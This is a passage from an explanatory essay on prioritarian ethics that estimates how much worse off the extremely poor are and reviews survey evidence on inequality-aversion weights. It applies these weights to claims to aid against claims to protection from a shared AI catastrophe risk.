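| Rich child | 5 | 90 | 90 | 6 |
| Rich adult | 80 | 89 | 89 | 81 |

Who is worst off changes with the measure, and often with the catastrophe too.

| Measure | Worst off if nothing happens | Worst off if all die next year |
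|---|---|---|
| Well-being this year | Both poor people | Both poor people |
| Lifetime well-being | Poor child, then poor adult | Poor child, then rich child |
| Years left | Rich adult (9) | All equal (1) |
| Years already had | Both children (5) | Both children (5) |
| Total years | Poor child (66) | Both children (6) |
| Full cup or fair innings of 70 years | Poor child (4 years short) | Both children (64 years short) |

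If poor people have worse health, ranking by lifetime QALYs would also put the poor child first in both columns. If everyone died next year, the rich child would come second.

Ranking people by years left gives the strangest result. It makes a rich 80-year-old the worst off of the four, despite his long and comfortable life, and treats a poor child as much better off than him. On its own, the number of years left is a poor guide to who has had a bad life, though someone might still count it as one consideration among several, since having little time left can be frightening.

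Ranking people by their well-being this year gives the same answer in both columns because a death next year doesn't change how anyone is living now. Time-slice prioritarians can still count the death as a great loss of good years without regarding the rich child as badly off because of it.

On the whole-life view, the rich child is the second worst off of the four rather than the best off. She dies with 6 units, compared with 30.5 for the poor adult. With logarithmic weights, a small benefit to her in that outcome would count about five times as much as the same benefit to him. The exact figures matter little here, since she would be better off than him only if each of her years were worth more than ten times as much as each of his. She would also be far worse off than a poor child who escaped the catastrophe and lived to 66. On these figures, any rich person who died before 33 would have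 had a worse life than that poor child.

This depends on the catastrophe happening. If its probability were 1 per cent, the rich child's expected lifetime well-being would be 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 6, or about 89.2, still the highest of the four. Expected-utility prioritarians would therefore give her very little priority, while final-utility prioritarians would weight her 6 units heavily in the outcome where she dies at 6.

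## How much worse off are people in extreme poverty?

Amina's 30 and Ben's 80 are only illustrations. To judge whether they are realistic, we need to know how little people in extreme poverty have, how long they live and how good those years are. We then need a way to put those facts on one scale.

### Who is extremely poor

The World Bank's international poverty line is $3.00 per person per day. It is measured in international dollars at 2021 prices, so it represents what $3.00 would have bought in the United States in 2021 and already accounts for lower prices in poor countries. For a family of six, the typical size of an extremely poor household, the line comes to $675 a month in 2026 prices, according to the World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*.

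In its latest estimate, the World Bank (2026) finds that 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of the world's population, lived below the line in 2024, and it projects 9.8 per cent for 2026. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the 2026 number at 811 million, more than half of them in nine economies. Our World in Data, using the Bank's figures, reports that 43 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa are extremely poor. In South Asia fewer than 2 per cent are, though more than 80 per cent live on only $3 to $10 a day. The World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty* reports that extremely poor people are also increasingly likely to be young, to live in the countryside and to have had little schooling.

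The World Bank sets its extreme poverty line at the median of low-income countries' national poverty lines, converted into international dollars. Its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) used lines from 23 countries. The median was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04 a day, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. The previous line was $2.15. The update, which also brought in new price and survey data, raised the estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million.

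Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates that inflation alone would have raised the poverty line to $2.38, and that about 540 million people would then have counted as extremely poor in 2024, instead of 817 million. Most of the remaining increase came from several poor countries raising their own poverty lines, mainly because better household surveys had begun to record more of what families consume. The same update showed that the world's poorest people had slightly more than economists had thought.

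Whether some 280 million people count as "extremely poor" depends on how statisticians set the poverty line. This matters a good deal on a sufficiency view that puts everyone below a threshold first, but little to prioritarians, who would give nearly the same weight to someone living on $2.90 a day as to someone on $3.10.

### Money, years and satisfaction

In 2026 the average extremely poor person consumes about $1.95 a day and the average person worldwide about $22, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. The average person thus consumes about 11 times as much, up from about 7 times in 1990. Even someone exactly on the United Kingdom's own poverty line has $32.45 a day, which is more than the worldwide average and nearly 17 times as much as the average extremely poor person has.

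The gap looks very different in other units. The table gives Our World in Data's figures for national poverty lines, which rise as countries get richer but are not average incomes. It also gives average life satisfaction for 2023 to 2025, from Happier Lives Institute's *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?* (2026), which lists 147 countries. The life expectancies are United Nations estimates for 2023, rounded to the nearest year.

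| | National poverty line, per day | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | $1.48 | 3.76 | 62 |
| Madagascar | $1.77 | 4.17 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | $32.45 | 6.69 | 81 |
| Norway | $43.16 | 7.24 | 83 |
| UK figure divided by DR Congo's | 21.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

A ratio of 22 in money shrinks to less than 2 in satisfaction and to 1.3 in years. The main reason is diminishing marginal utility. The British line is about four and a half doublings above the Congolese one, and the difference in satisfaction is 2.9 points, or roughly two-thirds of a point per doubling. Madagascar and Norway give almost the same figure. (Four countries can't show that income causes the difference, since rich countries also tend to have better health care and less war.)

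The scales also limit how large the ratios can be. Income has no upper limit, but the satisfaction scale stops at 10 and hardly anyone lives past 100. Some of the things that lengthen life most, such as clean water and vaccines, are also fairly cheap, so a country can close much of the gap in lifespan while it is still poor.

Child mortality seems to go against this pattern because deaths are rare in rich countries, which makes the ratio between death rates large. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) puts the death rate before age five 19 times higher in sub-Saharan Africa than in Australia and New Zealand, and 57 times higher in the worst country than in the best. The ratio between survival rates is much smaller. If 7 per cent of children die before five in one place and 0.37 per cent in another, the risk of death is 19 times as high in the first place, but the chances of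 surviving are 93 per cent and 99.6 per cent, a ratio of only 1.07.

The lost years are also spread unequally, which an average doesn't show. If life expectancy is 62 and 7 per cent of children die at about age one, everyone else lives to nearly 67 on average. Most people therefore lose fewer years than the average suggests, and the few who die as children lose almost a whole lifetime. Prioritarians who rank people by how well their whole lives go would regard those children as the worst off, and mosquito nets are mainly meant to protect children like them.

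The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) measures poverty with an index of ten indicators that don't include income. It counts someone as poor if their household falls short on indicators that make up at least a third of the total weight. An undernourished family member and the death of a child in the past five years each count for a sixth, so a household with both is poor whatever it earns. Lack of electricity counts for an eighteenth. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) finds that 1.2 billion people are poor on this measure, more than half of them children. In sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4 per cent of people are poor on the same measure.

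The number of people who are poor in this sense has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010, by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). The index can't be used to measure how much worse off these people are than the rich, because it covers only 108 countries in developing regions. Few households in Norway would have any of the listed deprivations, and all households without them would score zero, whether their lives were tolerable or excellent.

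### What priority weights need from a measure

Prioritarians could put any of these numbers into their formula, but the results would differ greatly. With logarithmic weights, a small gain to a Congolese person would count 22 times as much as the same gain to a British person if prioritarians used the poverty lines, and 1.8 times as much if they used life satisfaction. The larger figure comes from treating dollars as if they were well-being.

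A suitable measure has to track how well someone's life goes and allow comparisons between people. Life satisfaction is the best candidate here for meeting the first requirement, but it may not meet the second. Gallup, whose polls produced the figures, asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026) describes the top of the ladder as the best possible life "for them". A farmer who has never known anyone with a secure income may imagine a more modest best possible life than a Norwegian lawyer does, and the farmer's 4 would then represent a worse life than the lawyer's 4.

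The weights also need a meaningful zero. Money and years have obvious ones, but the bottom of the ladder is the worst life someone can imagine, which is presumably much worse than never having lived. The point at which a life is neither better nor worse than never having lived must be higher on the ladder, and its position can change a decision.

Suppose one programme would raise a typical Congolese person's satisfaction by 0.3 points, from 3.76, and another would raise a typical British person's by 0.6, from 6.69. The table shows the value of each gain with logarithmic weights.

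| Where zero lies on the ladder | Congolese person gains 0.3 | British person gains 0.6 | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.077 | 0.086 | The British one |
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.120 | The Congolese one |

The order changes because raising the zero point by 2 cuts the Congolese person's level by more than half but the British person's by less than a third.

A high zero has uncomfortable implications. Afghanistan's average is 1.45, so a zero at 2 would mean that the average Afghan has a life worse than never having lived. A zero at 5, the middle of the ladder, would mean the same for the average person in 46 of the 147 countries. The logarithm isn't defined below zero, so a prioritarian would need another formula for those people. They might also conclude that saving a poor person's life is sometimes no benefit, which very few people who give to charity believe. These implications are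 a reason to keep the zero fairly low, though they don't prove that it is low.

### Do poor people report too much satisfaction?

A common objection to using satisfaction is that people get used to hardship. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people deprived for a long time may accept their situation and want only what seems within reach. Their answers would then make their lives look better than they are, and a prioritarian who relied on those answers would give these people too little weight.

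The survey results suggest that people do not adapt completely to poverty. Average life satisfaction is 3.28 in Malawi and 3.25 in Sierra Leone, less than half of the 6.82 in the United States, whereas complete adaptation would make the averages about the same. Countries' averages also change over time. The *World Happiness Report 2026* finds that between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025 they rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. The Happier Lives Institute found that cash transfers to people in extreme poverty raised their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. That is a small effect, and it is hard to say whether the cash did little for people or they soon got used to having it.

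None of this rules out partial adaptation, and some of the national figures are puzzling. Mozambique's average is 5.34, slightly above Turkey's 5.30, while Botswana is far richer than Mozambique but averages 3.46. Mozambicans may have much better lives than people in Botswana, or people in the two countries may use the ladder differently.

How to interpret adaptation also depends on what makes a life good. If well-being consists in how people feel, someone who has made peace with poverty is better off for it, and their survey answer may need no correction. If well-being also includes things like health, education and freedom, that person is worse off than they think. Correcting for this would lower the estimated well-being of the poor and strengthen the case for giving them priority. It might also raise the estimated benefit of schooling or medicine, which can improve a person's life without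 changing their survey answer.

### Estimating two lifetime levels

We can now make a rough estimate of lifetime well-being by multiplying the number of years someone lives by how far those years are above zero on the ladder. This assumes that well-being adds up over time, as the whole-life view usually does. (On a time-slice view, we would compare only the ladder scores.)

Suppose an extremely poor person lives 60 years at a score of 3.5. That score is between the averages for Malawi and DR Congo, and the lifespan is slightly below DR Congo's because extremely poor people probably die earlier than their better-off neighbours. Suppose a rich person lives 82 years at a score of 7, which is close to the figures for the United Kingdom and Norway. An unusually good life, which sets the level of 100, might last 90 years at a score of 8, a little above even Finland's average of 7.76.

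If zero is at 1 on the ladder, the poor person's life comes to 60 × 2.5 = 150, the rich person's to 82 × 6 = 492, and the uncommonly good life to 90 × 7 = 630. If we set the uncommonly good life at 100, the poor person's life scores 24 and the rich person's 78. The table also shows how the scores change if we move the zero, or if adaptation makes the poor person's answers one point too high.

| Assumption | Extremely poor person | Rich person | Ratio |
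|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at 0 | 29 | 80 | 2.7 |
| Zero at 1 | 24 | 78 | 3.3 |
| Zero at 2 | 17 | 76 | 4.6 |
| Zero at 1, poor person's answers one point too high | 14 | 78 | 5.5 |

The levels of 30 and 80 are therefore reasonable, but they fit best if zero is the very bottom of the ladder and there is no correction for adaptation. Both assumptions favor a high estimate of how well poor people's lives go. A level in the low twenties seems a better guess for the poor person, while 80 is about right for the rich one.

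These estimates are very uncertain, even without any correction for adaptation. If a poor person lives 55 to 68 years at a score of 3 to 4.5, and the score that counts as zero is between 0 and 2, their level is between 10 and just over 40. For a rich person who lives 78 to 85 years at 6.5 to 7.5, the range is 65 to nearly 90. The rich person's level could therefore be 1.7 to 8.5 times the poor person's. A stricter definition of an uncommonly good life, such as 90 years at 9, would lower the central estimates to 21 for the poor person and 68 for the rich person without changing the ratio between them.

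The calculation also assumes that someone who is extremely poor now has always been poor and always will be. People do escape extreme poverty, though often not by much. 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and the World Bank describes most of them as one shock away from falling back into poverty. If the poor person's score rose from 3.5 to 5 at age 30, their lifetime level would be 31 instead of 24.

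These differences modestly change the earlier comparison between Amina's claim to aid and Ben's claim to a 1-in-100,000 cut in his risk of early death. With logarithmic weights and Amina starting at 30, her claim was about 13,750 times as strong as his. If she starts at 24 and still gains three units, it is about 17,000 times as strong. If she starts at 14, it is about 28,000 times as strong, roughly double the original figure.

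## How much extra weight should the worse off receive?

A gamma of 0 gives Amina no priority over Ben, and a gamma of 5 puts her three units ahead of his life. Most prioritarians want something in between, but the idea of priority doesn't determine a number. One way to look for one is to ask how much waste we would accept to help the worse-off person.

### The leaky-transfer test

Economists call the curves that gamma describes the Atkinson family, after Anthony Atkinson, who used them in 1970 to measure income inequality. For a given gamma, the relative weight of two people's gains depends only on the ratio between their levels. A small gain to someone at 15 therefore counts for more than an equal gain to someone at 40 by the same factor as it would if the two people were at 30 and 80.

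Suppose Ben's well-being is 80 and Amina's is 30, and we can transfer some from Ben to Amina but lose part of it in the process. With a gamma of 1, a unit counts about 2.7 times as much for Amina as for Ben, so a small transfer is worth making if more than 37.5 per cent of it reaches her.

| Gamma | Weight of a small gain at 30 compared with 80 | Share of a small transfer that can leak away | Least that must reach Amina if Ben loses 10 units |
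|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 39% | 6.7 units |
| 1 | 2.7 | 62.5% | 4.3 units |
| 2 | 7.1 | 86% | 1.7 units |

Large transfers can't lose quite as large a share and still be worthwhile, because Ben's units count for more as he becomes worse off and Amina's count for less as she becomes better off. Someone who would make small transfers only if less than half of each was lost has a gamma of about 0.7. At a gamma of 5, a small transfer would be worthwhile even if 99 per cent of it was lost.

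The test is harder than it looks, because nobody has ever moved well-being from one person to another. People tend to picture money instead, so they may accept a large leak only because money does more for Amina.

### What people choose in surveys

Health economists avoid this problem by asking about years of healthy life. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told people that the poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 healthy years and the richest fifth 74, then asked them to choose between two programmes. Programme A would add seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B would add three for the richest and eight for the poorest. Over seven questions, the poorest group's gain under B fell to two years, and the researchers calculated each person's gamma from the point at which they switched to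 A.

Among the 244 people who gave usable answers, the median respondent still chose B when it gave the poorest group four years, but not when it gave them three. That implies a gamma of 10.95 and a weight of about seven on the poorest group's health. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, put the same choices to 1,101 Dutch adults. Gamma is very sensitive to a single answer, since their median respondent switched just one question earlier, which lowers gamma to 5.36 and the weight to 2.6.

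The median can also hide deep disagreement. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) used slightly different starting levels, 58 and 72 years, and found a median gamma of 9.1 among 440 people. But about a third of them favoured the richest fifth even when this reduced total health, while 154 chose B every time, including in the last question, where B gave both groups less than A did. No prioritarian could choose B there, because prioritarians count every gain as good. In Canada, *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health* likewise found that nearly half of participants had very low aversion to health inequality and nearly half had very high aversion.

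Some of the extreme answers probably come from people who weren't paying attention or didn't understand the task. In the Dutch survey, 19.8 per cent of the low-quality responses that fitted a recognised pattern were B every time, compared with 4.9 per cent of the high-quality ones. Robson and colleagues based their median on the 472 people who passed their checks.

Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, used a different method that allows for mistakes. They gave 337 people in the UK a budget to divide among three imaginary individuals, some of whom got more health than others from the same resources. Treating the participants as one decision-maker gave a gamma of 1.4. When they estimated each person's gamma separately, the median was 3.2, and nearly a third of participants came close to caring only about the least healthy person.

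The next table compares these results with the answers Ottersen and colleagues collected about people with very different amounts of lifetime health. For the UK experiment, the weight at 62 and 74 years is calculated from the median gamma. The last column applies each gamma to Amina and Ben.

| Study | Healthy years compared | Weight on the worse off | Gamma | Weight at 30 compared with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
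| Robson and colleagues, England | 62 and 74 | 7.0 | 10.95 | 46,000 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, US | 58 and 72 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7,700 |
| Robson and colleagues, Netherlands | 62 and 74 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 190 |
| Robson and colleagues, UK experiment | 62 and 74 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 23 |
| Ottersen and colleagues | 25 and 70 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Ottersen and colleagues | 10 and 70 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The weights differ by a factor of four, but the gammas differ by a factor of about 18. If people thought in ratios, as the Atkinson formula assumes, they would give a much larger weight across a gap of 60 years than across a gap of 12. They may instead decide roughly how much more the worse-off group should count and pay little attention to how much worse off it is. This is only a guess, because the studies asked different people different questions. Still, it is a good reason not to apply the English gamma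 to Amina and Ben. That gamma implies giving up 46,000 units for Ben in order to gain one for Amina, which hardly anyone would do.

These studies mostly separate priority from risk aversion, because respondents choose for other people and are told that the programmes' effects are certain. The choices also involve healthy years instead of money. But a respondent may think that a 75th healthy year does a person less good than a 63rd, and their answer will then reflect that belief as well as any priority they give to the worse off.

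When a survey calls the groups "richest" and "poorest", the answers may reflect sympathy for the poor as well as concern for the unhealthy. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, found stronger aversion to inequality when the groups differed in social or economic position than when they had neutral names. In the Dutch survey, respondents considered unnamed groups first and then rich and poor ones, and the median answer was the same both times. Neither version can distinguish giving priority to the worse off from disliking inequality, because the programme that helps the worse off also narrows the gap between the groups.

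### Should weight depend on ratios or on rank?

If people don't think in ratios, prioritarians need another reason to use the Atkinson family. The first of two stages in Adler's case for it relies on three conditions that *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* sets out. Moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one without loss, so that the gap shrinks, must be an improvement. The well-being of people whom a choice doesn't affect must make no difference to the ranking. Very small changes in well-being must not reverse a clear ranking. A ranking that meets all three must be prioritarian if it also depends only on people's well-being, treats everyone impartially and always counts a gain as good.

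The second stage narrows the remaining curves to the Atkinson family. We could have set an unusually good life at 1,000 instead of 100, and multiplying everyone's level by ten shouldn't change which outcome is better. Among prioritarian formulas, only the Atkinson family always keeps the same ranking after such a change of scale without adjusting gamma.

The second stage is less convincing than the first. The Kolm curve, a rival formula, bases weights on the difference between two levels instead of their ratio. Its weights also stay the same after the change of scale if we divide its parameter by ten, as we would convert any other quantity with units. The UK experiment doesn't settle the matter either, since the Atkinson formula fitted people's choices only slightly better than Kolm's.

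Kolm's formula has its own difficulty with large gaps. If each one-unit step down the scale raises the weight by 2 per cent, a unit at 30 counts 2.7 times as much as a unit at 80. If each step raises it by 10 per cent, the unit at 30 counts 117 times as much. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefansson discuss problems of this kind, in which priority that seems modest over small differences becomes extreme over large ones. They find every way of avoiding these problems unpalatable.

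In *Relative priority*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) argues for weights based on rank rather than on ratios or differences. The lower a person ranks among everyone else, the more weight that person's good should get. On this view, inequality isn't bad in itself, and a low absolute level doesn't earn extra weight. In one of Buchak's examples, the worst off of three people gets a weight of 5, the next gets 3 and the best off gets 1. Levels of 100, 200 and 300 then score 5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300 = 1,400, while 200 for everyone scores 1,800.

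In an earlier article, Buchak defended the view by asking what risks we should take when choosing for a society without knowing which of its members we will be. The weights then reflect an attitude to risk, which other prioritarians try to keep separate from priority for the worse off.

Weighting people by rank would explain why people give similar weights across small and large gaps. But it breaks Adler's condition about people whom a choice doesn't affect. Suppose Amina is at 30, a neighbour is at 50 and a third person is at 80. With Buchak's example weights, Amina's units count about 1.7 times as much as the neighbour's. If the third person were at 10 instead, Amina would be in the middle and her neighbour would be the best off, so her units would count three times as much as his. It is odd that her priority over her neighbour should grow because someone else is worse off than both of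 them.

Buchak's weights also stay the same when the gap nearly closes. If Amina rose to 79 while Ben stayed at 80, she would keep her full priority over him as long as nobody's rank changed. That will be hard to accept for anyone who, like Parfit, gives people priority because their level is low, as Amina's was at 30.

### Official weights on money

Governments have used a formula of the same form, but with incomes in place of well-being. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British guide to appraising public spending, the weight on a group's gain is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A group whose median income is half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5. Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted results.

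The 1.3 is an estimate of how fast the marginal utility of income diminishes, so it isn't evidence that the British government gives priority to the worse off. The estimate isn't settled either, since HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for much the same quantity when comparing present and future benefits.

US regulators adopted income weights only briefly. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on assessing regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the revision's optional weights, which also reflected the fact that extra money is worth less to richer people. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. That April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*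 (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes.

Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, still argues for income weights. Acland puts the exponent between 1.2 and 2.0, based on studies of decisions such as insurance and saving. Insurance decisions also reflect attitudes to risk, so this exponent separates the value of money from risk aversion less cleanly than the health surveys do. Acland would cap the weights at 5 for the poorest and 0.2 for the richest, so that effects on very poor people don't overwhelm effects on everyone else, but admits that these limits are arbitrary. They would matter a great deal for global poverty, since someone with a thirtieth of the median income would get a weight of about 83 under the British formula and 5 under Acland's cap.

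Priority can be applied on top of such weights, as long as the two steps stay separate. Suppose Ben's income is 20 times Amina's. With an exponent of 1.3, an extra dollar adds about 49 times as much to her well-being as to his. If gamma is 1, each unit of her well-being then counts 2.7 times as much as a unit of his, so giving her the dollar is worth about 131 times as much as giving it to him. The first step uses their incomes and the second uses their levels of well-being. Using the income ratio of 20 in both steps would wrongly give about 980. Amina's claim to three units is already measured in well-being, so it needs only the second step.

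Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and Marginal Utility of Income* that every method of estimating how much more a dollar helps a poor person needs strong assumptions, so people must choose the weights by judgement. Judgement seems even more necessary for gamma, since no insurance or saving decision could show how much one person's well-being should count against another's.

### A reasonable range

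For Amina and Ben, a gamma between 0.5 and 2 seems the most defensible, which gives her units between 1.6 and 7 times the weight of his. Ottersen and colleagues asked about people whose lifetime health differed at least as widely as Amina's and Ben's well-being, and the answers fall near the bottom of this range. The UK experiment's estimate of 1.4 gives a weight of about 4. The top of the range matches the weight of seven in the English and American surveys, if people were choosing a weight and not a gamma. Much higher values depend on applying judgements about a gap of 12 or 14 years to a far larger one.

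Surveys can't rule out a gamma of 0, because utilitarians could be right even if most people disagree with them. But only about 3 per cent of respondents in England, 1 per cent in the US and 8 per cent in the Netherlands maximised total health.

The same gammas give quite different weights at other levels of well-being. The table includes the lower estimates of a poor person's level and the poor child who dies at six with a lifetime well-being of 3.

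| Levels compared | Gamma 0.5 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 80 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 24 and 78 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| 14 and 78 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 3 and 80 | 5.2 | 27 | 711 |

A gamma of 2 looks reasonable for two adults at 30 and 80, but it makes a small gain to the dying child worth 711 times as much as the same gain to Ben. Someone who finds that excessive has a reason to prefer a gamma nearer 1 or a weighting curve that is less steep near zero.

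## When rich and poor face the same risk, whose claim is stronger?

Work that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe killing everyone would protect Amina and Ben equally, but they can still have unequal claims to that protection. An early death would reduce Ben's lifetime well-being from 80 to 40 and Amina's from 30 to 15. Ben would lose more, but Amina would lose hers from a lower level, where priority to the worse off gives each unit more weight.

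Without priority to the worse off, Ben's claim to safety is stronger than Amina's by 40 to 15. At a gamma of 1, their claims are equal, because each would lose half and a logarithmic scale counts every halving as the same loss. At a gamma of 2, her claim is about 2.7 times as strong as his. So on these figures, anyone who thinks the poor have the stronger claim to protection from a shared danger needs a gamma above 1.

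### More priority does not always favour aid

Giving more priority to the worse off strengthens Amina's claim to aid, but also her claim to safety. So it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for aid, as it would if Ben were the only person with a claim to safety. The table shows how large a cut in risk must be for each person's claim to safety to equal Amina's claim to the three units of aid.

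| Gamma | Ben's claim to safety ties at | Amina's claim to safety ties at | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 points | 20 points | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 13.75 | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Amina's claim to aid is the strongest only if the AI work would cut the risk by less than the figure in the last column, which rises until gamma reaches 1 and then falls. Suppose the work would cut the risk by 10 points. With no priority to the worse off, Ben's claim to safety is stronger than Amina's claim to aid. At a gamma of 1, her claim to aid is the strongest. At a gamma of 2, her own claim to safety is stronger than her claim to aid. At a gamma of 3, the figure is only 5.8 points, lower than with no priority.

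This happens because aid gives Amina the units between 30 and 33, while safety protects the units between 15 and 30. As gamma rises, the lower units gain weight faster. Strong priority to the worse off favors Amina over Ben, but it also gives more weight to the units she would lose by dying young than to those aid would add if she lived out a poor life.

The result assumes that the catastrophe threatens Amina and that the AI work protects her as much as it protects Ben. If the work protected only rich countries, giving more priority to the worse off would always favour aid. The result also assumes that the aid improves Amina's life without saving it. If the aid were a mosquito net that might prevent an equally early death, both of her claims would concern the same units between 15 and 30, and changing gamma wouldn't affect which claim was stronger.

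The weights also have to apply within a single life, as final-utility prioritarians believe. Expected-utility and restricted prioritarians judge what is best for Amina alone by her expected well-being, which favours aid until the cut reaches 20 points. On their views, giving more priority to the worse off never makes safety better than aid for Amina herself.

The sums also leave out the chance that a catastrophe prevents Amina from benefiting from the aid. If the aid helps her only when no catastrophe happens, and the AI work removes the whole risk, the ties at gammas of 0, 1 and 2 occur at 7.0, 12.1 and 8.3 points, the same pattern as before.

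Few donors could cut the risk by close to 10 percentage points. For a cut of 1 in 100,000, Amina's claim to aid is about 9,100 times as strong as her own claim to safety, even at a gamma of 2.

### What a cut in risk is worth

Economists usually value safety by what people would pay for it. If someone would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, their value per statistical life (VSL) is $50 × 100,000, or $5 million. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares this measure with utilitarian and prioritarian ones. In its model, people live through a single period and differ only in their wealth and their chance of surviving it. The social value of risk reduction is how fast a policy's overall value rises as one person's chance of survival rises.

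In the table, u is a person's well-being if they survive, v is their well-being if they die, U is their expected well-being, and g′ is the weight on a small gain.

| Rule | Value of a small cut in risk | If the person is richer | If their baseline risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL | (u − v) divided by the expected benefit of an extra dollar | Rises | Rises |
| No priority | u − v | Rises | No change |
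| Final-utility prioritarianism | g(u) − g(v) | Depends on the curves | No change |
| Expected-utility prioritarianism | g′(U) × (u − v) | Depends on the curves | Rises |

In this model, VSL rises with wealth because richer people have more to lose by dying and because each dollar matters less to them. Suppose again that Ben's income is 20 times Amina's and that an extra dollar benefits her about 49 times as much as it benefits him. Ben would lose 2.7 times as much as Amina by dying, but his VSL is about 131 times hers, mostly because money matters less to him.

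Governments seldom apply this reasoning fully. American agencies generally use one average value of life for everyone, and Adler and colleagues mention that regulators rejected a higher value for airline passengers, even though the passengers would have paid for the extra safety themselves. An early report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used a lower value of life for poor countries, which was among the most disputed parts of the report.

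Prioritarians can't guarantee that an equal cut in risk has the same value for everybody, as someone who objects to these differences may want. According to the 2013 article, this holds under final-utility prioritarianism only in special conditions, such as when the weights are logarithmic and death reduces everyone's well-being by the same proportion. Amina and Ben meet both conditions when gamma is 1, so their claims are then equal.

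Real people of the same age probably wouldn't lose the same share of their lifetime well-being. By the earlier estimates, an extremely poor 30-year-old would live to 60 and reach a lifetime level of 24, while a rich one would live to 82 and reach 78. If well-being builds up evenly over their lives and both die now, the poor person ends up at 12 and the rich person at about 28.5, so the poor person loses half and the rich person almost two-thirds. The short life expectancy that helps make the poor person badly off also leaves them with less to lose. At a gamma of 1, the rich person's claim to safety is about 1.45 times as strong, and the two claims become equal only at a gamma of about 1.4.

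Final-utility prioritarians face a starker version of this problem when death would leave two people at the same level. Suppose a poor child would reach 33 and a rich child 90, and an early death would leave either of them at 3. Survival would raise the rich child further from the same starting point, so the rich child has the stronger claim whatever the value of gamma. Even when gamma is 2, that claim is about 6 per cent stronger. On this view, the poor have a stronger claim to safety only if death would leave them worse off than it would leave the rich, and by enough to make up for their smaller loss.

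### Age can matter more than wealth

A model with a single period can't represent age. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) therefore models each person's whole life, with an income and a chance of survival for each year. Without priority to the worse off, the value of saving someone is their expected lifetime well-being if they survive this year, minus their lifetime well-being if they die now. The two prioritarian formulas work as before, but use lifetime well-being.

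In this model, the value of saving a person depends on when that person is rich or poor. A higher past income makes no difference to utilitarians, because dying doesn't take away what the person has already had. For both kinds of prioritarian, it lowers the value of saving the person. A higher future income raises that value for utilitarians and final-utility prioritarians, but may raise or lower it for expected-utility prioritarians.

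Two people can therefore have the same lifetime total and very different claims to survive. Suppose two 40-year-olds will each reach a lifetime total of 60 units if they survive. The first has had a hard life and has 20 units so far. The second has had a comfortable life and has 40, but will be poor from now on. The first would lose 40 units by dying now, and the second would lose 20. Logarithmic weights increase the ratio between their claims from 2 to about 2.7. The person who is about to become poor has the weaker claim, which will seem wrong to anyone who judges people by how they fare now.

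Prioritarians also put more weight on saving the young. *Fair innings?* uses an example from the philosopher Greg Bognar, in which a dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either patient. If each year adds one unit, a final-utility prioritarian with logarithmic weights values the drug at ln(30/20), or 0.41, for the younger patient and ln(80/70), or 0.13, for the older one, so the younger patient's claim is about three times as strong. Adler and colleagues prove that, for two people who differ only in age, both kinds of prioritarian always favour the younger one more than utilitarians do, which is not always true of VSL.

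They then estimated these values for Americans at five points in the income distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, assuming that people stay at the same percentile all their lives and that the benefit of income grows with its logarithm. Without priority, saving a richer person was worth more at every age. At a gamma of 1, income made almost no difference, though age still did, and at a gamma of 2, saving a richer person was worth less. Under the utilitarian and prioritarian rules, the value at the 90th percentile was between 0.5 and 3 times the value at the 10th, while for VSL it was generally over 20 times.

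According to the paper, the results for a gamma of 1 fit the widely held view that lifesaving should favour the young and ignore income. This supports moderate priority only weakly, because the near-equality depends on the paper's measure of well-being and few Americans live in extreme poverty.

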